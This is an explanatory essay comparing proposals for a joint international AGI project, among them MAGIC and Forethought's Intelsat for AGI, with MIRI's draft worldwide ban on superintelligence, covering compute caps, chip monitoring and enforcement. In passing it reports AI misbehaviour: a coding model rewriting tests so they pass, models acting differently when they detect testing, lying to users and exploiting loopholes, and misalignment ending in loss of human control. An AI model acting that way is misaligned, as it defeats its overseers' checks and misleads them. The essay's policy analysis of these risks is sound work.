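# A joint international AGI project or a worldwide ban: two designs for coordinating on advanced AI

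## What the two designs are and what both are meant to prevent

Since 2023, researchers have drafted two kinds of international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. In one, several governments sponsor and oversee a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. In the other, governments prohibit everyone, including their own companies and agencies, from developing frontier AI until they have good reason to think it can be done safely. Supporters of both want to keep companies and states from competing to build machines that nobody yet knows how to control. The designs overlap, because a joint project needs a ban on all other projects if it is to be the only one in the world, and most people who propose a ban expect supervised development to replace it eventually.

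### What the agreements would regulate

The term "AGI" has no unified definition, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis note in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They quote one that OpenAI uses, under which the system must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires more. Under its definition, the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system could meet OpenAI's definition well before it met Forethought's, so two governments could agree to control "AGI" and still disagree about whether anyone had built it.

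Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to come first and worry that ASI could follow quickly. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next, and according to the paper this could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt development before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research.

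According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" for AI in general, though the order does not change the legal definition of AI, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains. A White House document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software.

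Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training is an automated process that adjusts the model's weights, a list of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers in current systems, until the model's outputs score well. Whoever copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training, so anyone who wants to keep a monopoly on AGI has to worry about theft.

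A training run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the report summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Frontier training means runs near the top of the current range, which produce the most capable general-purpose models.

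Most proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run is illegal or needs approval. Hausenloy and colleagues explain that proposals target compute because training at this scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find, while algorithms and data are much harder to track.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about a factor of 3 per year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years permit models as capable as today's methods produce with about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (3⁵ × 10²⁴), more than twice the mark that the largest runs passed in 2025. The rate is an average over past years, and single inventions have exceeded it. Hausenloy and colleagues respond by lowering the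 threshold over time. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into more efficient methods.

### Four dangers

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the worst case, people can no longer control the system. In a minor case, a coding model asked to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Nobody can yet determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights, or set them directly, so developers have to infer from its behaviour whether training has produced the intended goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that this inference is becoming less reliable because models more often distinguish test settings from real use.

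The larger danger both designs are meant to prevent is AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. Estimates of its likelihood are opinions with no track record. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, respondents from top AI conferences estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most put it below 10%, but 38% put it at 10% or more. Scher and colleagues argue that regulators of nuclear power and other hazards act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

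*Misuse* means that people deliberately do harm with a capable model, as when someone with little training in biology uses one to help make a pathogen. The evidence is much weaker for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In the case of cyberattacks, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations.

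*Racing* means that developers or states fear a rival will build advanced AI first, and so take risks they would otherwise avoid. A company might cut its safety testing from three months to two weeks because a competitor has announced a launch date. Racing does much of its harm by making misalignment and misuse more likely. Between states it is also dangerous in itself, because a government that expects a rival's AI to cancel out its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike early.

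*Power concentration* means that a small group or a single state gains lasting, unchecked control through advanced AI. For instance, a president who could replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems would no longer depend on people being willing to obey. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it.

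People who agree on this list can still rank the dangers differently, and the ranking partly explains which design they favour. Scher and colleagues expect humanity to survive the other catastrophes but not to be able to undo misalignment, so they ask whether anyone should be building advanced AI at all. Forethought thinks most of the gain from a joint project comes from a monopoly on AGI, which gives the developer time to go slowly, and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Given the concern about dictatorship, who controls the project matters about as much as how careful it is.

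### Why a developer that fears the danger may still race

Some of the people building frontier AI say publicly that it may be catastrophic. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes it would be built without him. Developers face a collective action problem, since each might prefer that all of them slow down but loses by slowing down alone.

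In a toy example with invented scores, developers A and B each choose to slow down or race. Each scores 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the racer scores 2. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down earns A 3p on average, and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A therefore does better by slowing down only if p is above one half. Both developers would most like both to slow down, but they will still race if each thinks the other will probably race.

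The lone racer's score could be 4 instead of 2, because sole possession of AGI might be worth more than a share in a safer world. A's expected score from racing would then be 1 + 3p, which is higher than the 3p from cooperating, whatever A believes about B.

The two versions need different remedies. If suspicion is the only problem, verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) can be enough, because it raises p. If a lone racer does come out ahead, the agreement must also change the scores, with penalties for racing or rewards for staying out. It is unclear which version better describes the United States and China, and both designs provide for either. Scher and colleagues combine monitoring of AI chips with sanctions. Forethought would give countries that stop frontier training a share of the joint project's profits, and would exclude countries that don't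 stop from AI-related trade.

A developer that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. These rough figures depend on gaps between companies that change with every release. Governments that might restrain the companies also face competitive pressure. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make a state reluctant to regulate its own developers adequately, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

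All this assumes that the parties want a general slowdown. A government that thinks the danger is slight, or that expects to win the race safely, does not want one, and better verification will not change its mind. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

### Three questions that separate the designs

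Three questions are enough to tell the proposals apart. May anyone build frontier AI now? Who decides? And what may outsiders not do?

The table applies them to four proposals. MAGIC is the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose as the world's only developer of advanced AI. "Intelsat for AGI" is Forethought's plan for a US-led coalition, named after the international satellite organisation. The bridge-powers blueprint is the plan in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, talent and data. The MIRI agreement is the draft treaty by Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

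| Proposal | May anyone build now? | Who decides? | What may outsiders not do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes, the consortium alone | The member states, under a treaty | Train above a compute cap (suggested: 10²⁴ FLOP) |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | Yes, companies under contract to the project | Member countries, by votes in proportion to investment; the US has 52%, and major decisions need two thirds | Train above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval |
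| Bridge-powers blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues | Yes, the partnership and everyone else | The partner countries together | No restriction proposed |
| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | No, nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP | A council that starts with the US and China | The same as members: train above 10²⁴ FLOP or do research that advances towards ASI |

In the last column, MAGIC and the MIRI agreement are nearly the same. Both would make it illegal for a company to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and governments would use much the same means to find the company's chips and stop it. A classification by Ho and colleagues helps explain why. They divide the possible tasks of international AI institutions into two groups, one for research, development and access to the technology, and the other for making and enforcing rules, including control over chips and other inputs. The bridge powers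 would take on only the development, while the MIRI agreement is almost entirely rules. An exclusive joint project, whose members forbid frontier development outside it, needs both. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, acknowledges this and relies on a global compute cap to keep the consortium out of a race.

The main difference between an exclusive project and a prohibition is whether an authorised builder exists now, and even this is partly a matter of timing. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and would have to prove them safe before going further. If it could not, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, so their design could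 also lead to an authorised builder, though possibly not for decades.

Some familiar objections therefore don't favour either design. For example, if governments cannot detect secret training runs, that undermines the exclusive project's monopoly as much as the ban. The arguments that separate the designs are about whether the authorised builder would be careful enough, who would command it, and whether having one makes outsiders more willing to stay out.

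Exclusivity can also be more or less strict. Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times MAGIC's, or about six years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year. It is well above the 10²⁶ mark of 2025, while MAGIC's threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1. Forethought's proposal is also slightly inconsistent about how strict the rule should be. Its summary has members ban all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty lets them exceed the threshold with approval, under oversight to verify that the new model cannot meaningfully automate AI research.

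A non-exclusive project differs because it only adds a competitor. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They fear that everyone outside the United States and China must choose between depending on those countries' systems and falling behind, so they propose a partnership to catch up. If the partnership succeeded, it would make power less concentrated by spreading it among more states. It would not directly slow a race, and a third serious competitor could well make one worse.

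The partnership might still affect an exclusive project by giving its members bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues expect that frontier models built by the members would strengthen their position in later negotiations over AI. Forethought lists a threat by US allies to build their own AGI programme among the pressures that could lead the US government to share control of a joint project.

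## The case for one joint international project

Supporters of an exclusive joint project expect somebody to build AGI eventually. They want the builder to have no rival close behind it and more than one state to control it. The two most detailed plans differ mainly over speed. MAGIC would hold development near its current level until researchers could show that going further was safe, while Intelsat for AGI would train larger models than anyone else.

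### MAGIC: one laboratory for the world

Many proposals for AI regulation have auditors examine a model after its developer has trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues consider this too late, because a model's capabilities can grow quickly during training. They want somebody to watch each large run and stop it if dangerous capabilities appear, and they conclude that all advanced development has to move into one closely supervised institution, with a moratorium everywhere else. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, since inspectors with the power to stop a run could also work inside several companies. The better argument for a single institution is that it would have no competitors.

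Nobody understands today's AI models well enough to predict what they can do, so the laboratory's researchers would look for replacements. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery costs almost nothing, so every member state could have it. General-purpose systems would come later, if the consortium judged them safe enough, and members would then share the profits as well. In *Taking control*, world leaders and AI experts would make that safety judgement.

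Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for safer architectures, and that safer systems would probably be less capable than ordinary ones. If nobody found a safer architecture, MAGIC would have to stop building, and the plan would amount to a ban on advanced AI alongside a research institute.

Security would be strict. The computers would have no connection to the internet, staff would work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. This is partly because safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a method for getting the same capability out of a smaller model might make that model easier to understand, but it could also make the largest existing models much more powerful if applied to them. The secrecy conflicts with the promise of open membership, so Hausenloy and colleagues would open the moratorium to as many states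 as possible but limit access to the research to a few people. They also admit that one closed laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a fallback.

The MAGIC paper argues that the world would be safer with MAGIC, but it explicitly does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. It only sketches how a moratorium might begin. The United States and a few other countries with most of the frontier developers would adopt national moratoria, then build a treaty on them.

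### Intelsat for AGI, step by step

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's proposal, puts political feasibility first among his requirements. He presents the plan as work in progress, from a line of research he does not currently intend to continue. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, and spells them out so that others can criticise them. His model is Intelsat, the US-led organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a more useful precedent than the Manhattan Project or the CERN physics laboratory, which most writers look to, because it was commercial and people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

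The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which advanced chip production depends on. MacAskill would like the smaller democracies to form a group before negotiating with the United States, because they could bargain better together. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later, though only countries would vote. China could join this way, but MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. He also leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely.

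Members would invest money in return for equity, and the US would keep a majority of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits of an international project. Leaving the other decisions to the US would make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

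The project would contract one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of building a new laboratory, and would own the models they produced. It would also pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than those the companies would otherwise carry out. Governments could help by committing years in advance to buy chips, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules.

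MacAskill wants the joint project to start fairly soon, because he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would put so much into one project. Abecassis and colleagues project far lower costs. They estimate that the leading run of 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion and that costs will grow 2.4-fold a year, which would make it about $38 billion in 2030. They warn that these figures are unreliable, and they cite one forecast of more than $1 trillion for a whole computing cluster in 2030. If the lower projection is more accurate, governments have more time than MacAskill thinks.

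In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes that the joint project have a monopoly only on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, because automating that research could accelerate progress. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise those that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting systems.

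MacAskill thinks this narrower rule is enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such runs. The project could test their models at intervals during training and place its own supervisors on their staff. Companies would have little reason to cheat if they could make large profits legally and breaking the rule could mean prison. Deciding which models the rule covers is difficult, because AI research consists largely of programming and companies will want to sell models that program well. MacAskill admits that others might also retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things, and that these problems may be too hard to solve.

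Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the threshold and did not attack its members. They would receive a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all of this. The arrangement would be provisional, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

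### The argument, premise by premise

The case for Intelsat for AGI rests on four claims:

1. Countries that pool their resources will get well ahead of everyone else.
2. A project that is well ahead can afford to slow down or stop when development becomes dangerous.
3. If several states control the project, no single state can use AGI to dominate the others or turn itself into a dictatorship.
4. Outsiders who share in the benefits have less reason to race, steal the model's weights or attack.

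The claim about a lead is partly right, but the allies would add little computing power. According to data that Abecassis and colleagues use, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and China had 231,000. The other six G7 members together had 79,000, which would have added about 7% to the American total. The G7 and MacAskill's nine founders are different groups, but they overlap enough for the comparison to be useful.

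The founders' control over chip production is worth much more. The Dutch company ASML is almost the only one that can make the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World*. The founders could send new chips to the project first and keep them from rivals. Most of the remaining advantage would come from combining the computing power of American companies and spending more on each training run, and a purely American project could also do both.

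If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, a training run three times larger than a rival's would give the project a lead of about one year over a rival that never increased its compute, and a run ten times larger would give it about two years. A rival that increased its compute would catch up sooner, and one that stole the weights would catch up at once.

Other researchers at the same institute doubt that the lead would last. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine merging all Western AGI projects into one. They point out that China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so faster. China would also have a stronger motive to steal the weights or to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies.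 They don't know whether the American lead would grow or shrink, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify.

The claim that a lead makes a pause possible is more plausible, and MacAskill thinks that even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems were rapidly improving one another. But a leader doesn't have to use the time to pause. Hadshar and Davidson worry that politicians who had justified a merger as the way to beat China would find it harder to stop at the critical moment, even with a longer lead. MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model, but it doesn't list starting or stopping a training run among the major decisions. The members would have to write the rules for that later, in a safety policy that also needs two thirds of the votes. Any founder could in principle force a stop with the kill switches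 in the data centres.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the main reason for wanting several governments in control. The first project to build AGI decides which goals and rules to train into it. If AI systems then improved one another fast enough, that project might gain the power to disarm every other state, and would in effect govern the world. MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody can rule this out on present evidence. They would rather a coalition held that power than one government, because the other members could oppose one that became more authoritarian.

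MacAskill adds that each member would fear losing its independence to the others, and would insist on checks before it joined. He proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founding countries so that none could use them alone. This would make seizing power harder, provided the checks still worked after the project had become enormously powerful.

The claim about shared benefits is weakest for the countries that matter most, those that could build AGI themselves. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive a little under 1% of the project if every country qualified, which is worth very little compared with having its own AGI. For a country that could never build AGI, even a much smaller stake might be attractive,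 since it would cost nothing.

Access to AI products and the threat of exclusion from trade would probably matter more to a potential rival. MacAskill expects countries with many useful AI systems to feel less left behind and to have more to lose from a conflict. A rival would also have to believe the promise to respect its sovereignty, and it is hard to see who could enforce that promise against a project with a monopoly on AGI.

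### MacAskill's alternatives and doubts

MacAskill compares his plan with three others. A project run by the US government alone would probably make decisions faster and have fewer people who could leak its secrets. He thinks its great drawback is that it would leave one country in control of AGI, with a higher risk of dictatorship.

Regulated private companies would spread power more widely and probably innovate more. But they would also keep competing, and MacAskill thinks more government involvement could protect the model weights better. Hadshar and Davidson are less worried about this competition because regulation could restrain it, and because competitors have reasons to expose each other's unsafe products and make their own look safer.

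A project run by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of racing or war. MacAskill considers it less feasible than his own plan because it would have to make larger concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

He tentatively ranks his own plan first among those he thinks feasible. His main hesitations are that nobody has governed a technology this way before, that an intergovernmental body might be slow and make bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

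The objection applies to Intelsat for AGI only to the extent that the other founders fail to restrain the United States, because Hadshar and Davidson were not examining a design with nine governments in charge.

MacAskill has also become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems which improve their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken his case. Without a sudden acceleration, the first project to build AGI would be unlikely to govern the world, and there might be no short critical period when a pause would be especially valuable.

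### Pooling without a monopoly

The bridge-powers blueprint addresses a different concern, dependence on American or Chinese models. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a dependent country could have its data copied or its access cut off. They see no way for a mid-sized economy to build frontier models alone, because the United States and China have so much of the world's computing capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise holds that no middle power can match either country on its own, but that middle powers can keep some technological independence by working together.

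The economic argument for pooling is that training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Ten countries sharing a $6.6 billion training run would pay $660 million each, and each could then pay for as much use as its population needed.

Abecassis and colleagues rely on European plans for five large computing centres, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many the partnership could recruit, because it includes people who left their home countries long ago and now work for American companies.

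The blueprint keeps a weaker form of the claim about pooling, one of the four behind Intelsat for AGI. The partners would pool their resources to catch up, and Abecassis and colleagues say that they need not lead the field to have influence. The claim about pausing no longer applies, since a developer without a lead falls further behind whenever it stops. The partners would still share control among themselves, but they would influence the United States and China through competition and bargaining. The partnership would not reward outsiders for staying out of the race, because it would not ask them to.

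Governments have taken a few steps in this direction. According to Open Canada, Canada and Germany have given $300 million to LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the blueprint, is working on safer AI. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that seven European countries launched a non-profit laboratory with public computing power and industrial partners on 2 December 2026. The French presidency values the resources for the laboratory's first phase at over €1 billion, some of it in computing time and engineering help.

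The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously. On H100 chips at a typical 40% of their maximum speed, that would provide roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, about as much as one of the largest training runs of 2025 used. However, the laboratory would divide the time among many projects. Its founders want to work on simulation and models of the physical world, and they have not announced an attempt to build AGI.

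### Whether a joint project brings AGI sooner

A project that makes training runs 3 or 10 times larger would probably reach AGI earlier, leaving people less time to work on controlling it. MacAskill accepts that his plan would accelerate AI development, but he would gladly have AGI earlier if its developers had more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start.

He argues that a month of delay would produce much more safety research once AI systems can do research than it does now, because developers could put large numbers of them to work on safety. He thinks this could work even if the systems' goals were not quite right, because people could still control AI researchers of roughly human ability, or pay them.

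Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much AI researchers speed up safety research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the project, AI researchers arrive in 48 months and the leading developer is 3 months ahead of its nearest rival. With the project, they arrive in 36 months and the lead is 12 months. The world loses 12 months of preparation before they arrive and gains 9 months in which the leader can safely pause. If AI researchers multiply the monthly output of safety research by *m*, the gain is equivalent to 9*m* months of present-day work and the loss is 12, so the gain exceeds the loss when *m* is above about 1.3. At *m* = 10, the gain is 90 months, more than seven times the loss.

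But if China speeds up as well and the lead stays at 3 months, or if the project has its 12 months and decides not to pause, the world has lost a year and gained nothing. The sum also leaves out work that AI researchers may not be able to speed up, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties. And it assumes that the first AI researchers would sincerely help with safety. MacAskill's plan would also speed up progress towards such systems, while Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds them.

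MAGIC mostly avoids the objection because it requires proof of safety first. The bridge powers would add another developer to the race, though Abecassis and colleagues do not expect that developer to overtake the leaders soon.

For Intelsat for AGI, the answer also depends on how well the limit on outsiders works. If everyone else stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP, the project could keep its lead without enormous training runs. MacAskill wants such runs partly to attract companies and partly to stay ahead of anyone who ignores the limit. The project could instead start with only the limit and delay the larger runs until somebody broke it, but by then it might not have time to build the data centres.

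## The case for prohibiting superintelligence everywhere

Supporters of a prohibition want a limit on training that exempts no project. They think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, so they distrust every builder, no matter how many governments supervise it. The most detailed version of this position is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025.

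### The argument for stopping everyone

Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with its developers' intentions, and that companies are not on course to learn how before they build one. They cite easier problems that remain unsolved. With the right wording, users can still get a model to produce what its developer tried to block. Models also still lie to users and exploit loopholes in tasks, despite developers' best efforts.

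Engineers often learn from such failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot rely on doing so, because much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. They also argue that a superintelligence in one country would threaten all the others, and they compare building even one outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

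Advocates of a ban argue that regulators and international standards bodies don't know how to align advanced AI either. This is their answer to people who accept the argument so far but hope a more careful institution could take over from the companies. An inspector can check that a developer followed a safety procedure, but this helps only if the procedure works. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until somebody has found a procedure that does.

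The argument is stronger against Intelsat for AGI, which would train larger models from the start, than against MAGIC, which would also stop if its researchers could not prove that going further was safe. The argument also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the agreement, calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. The full draft treats even a 10% chance of extinction as enough to justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, or who expects companies to solve alignment for commercial reasons, could accept the rest of the argument and still reject the ban. Scher and colleagues hope to win over some of these people on the grounds that a halt would also postpone mass unemployment and make AI harder to misuse.

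### What the MIRI agreement would prohibit

The draft agreement defines superintelligence, for legal purposes, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban on superintelligence alone would be almost impossible to enforce, because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it. Members would therefore also have to prevent activities that materially advance towards it. They would assume that any developer that exceeded the agreement's limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

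The main limit would make it illegal to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. The ban would allow people to keep using these models, since many have published weights that no government could recall, but not to train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Developers would need permission for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to submit their code and data to the agreement's technical body and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, on site. A German university training a model with 10²³ FLOP, for example, would need both signatures. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology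 and self-driving cars. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Someone with hidden chips could ignore all of this, so members would also have to control hardware by putting every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and larger clusters would reach it much sooner. The times in the table assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format. The last column gives the target date for registering clusters of each size.

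| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable, from an appendix, fits badly with the draft's rule that members must find and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days.

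Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters would move them into larger facilities and use them remotely. Authorities would look for existing chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced processors and the memory they need. Monitored chips could run existing models, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

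Members would also ban or supervise research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the limits. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. National agencies would punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in these fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War.

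If a country began building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the agreement, members would normally start with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review each attack. It would decide by consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself.

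Similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out to deter governments that see superintelligence as an opportunity. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

### Why it bans research, and why it would start now

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but propose them because algorithmic progress makes any cap on compute less effective. If it continued, ever smaller clusters would become dangerous, until inspectors had to monitor consumers' own computers. That might be impossible, and Scher and colleagues would consider it wrong even if it were possible. Sudden improvements could also come with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given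 capability by a factor of about 7, equal to around two years of average progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would hardly matter.

The boundary of the research ban would be hard to draw. Research on a specific application such as drug discovery would stay legal, but a better way to train a drug-discovery model may also be a better way to train a general one. The draft leaves such cases to a division of the technical body.

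The plan is to halt development before anyone builds a dangerous system, partly because nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous. Stopping early is also much easier to enforce. If a model could do serious harm only after more training, inspectors just have to prevent that training. If it could already cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, they also have to check what everyone uses it for. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to create this problem. Governments that signed later would have to make that judgement again for the models in use by then. Waiting would also give companies time to spread more chips around the world and states time to build secret data centres.

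The halt could last decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to plan for a longer one because governments could end it early, for instance once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success. Governments would also need time to prepare for unemployment and to prevent misuse and power concentration.

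MacAskill would rather pause later, when AI systems can do safety research and a month of delay achieves more. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on this help. The first AGIs might not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also need AGIs that were already aligned, or a way to get useful work out of ones that weren't. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers had a detailed version of it and were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

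A long halt has its own risk, because members have to keep finding hidden projects for as long as it lasts. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project succeed and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

### Costs, and a gradual route

Scher and colleagues concede that under their agreement the world would miss out on useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could expose sensitive information and that governments could abuse some of their new powers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but warn that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective.

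The proponents of this ban see no political will for a full ban, so they sketch how governments might get there gradually. The United States and China would start by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. The agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tested ways to verify them.

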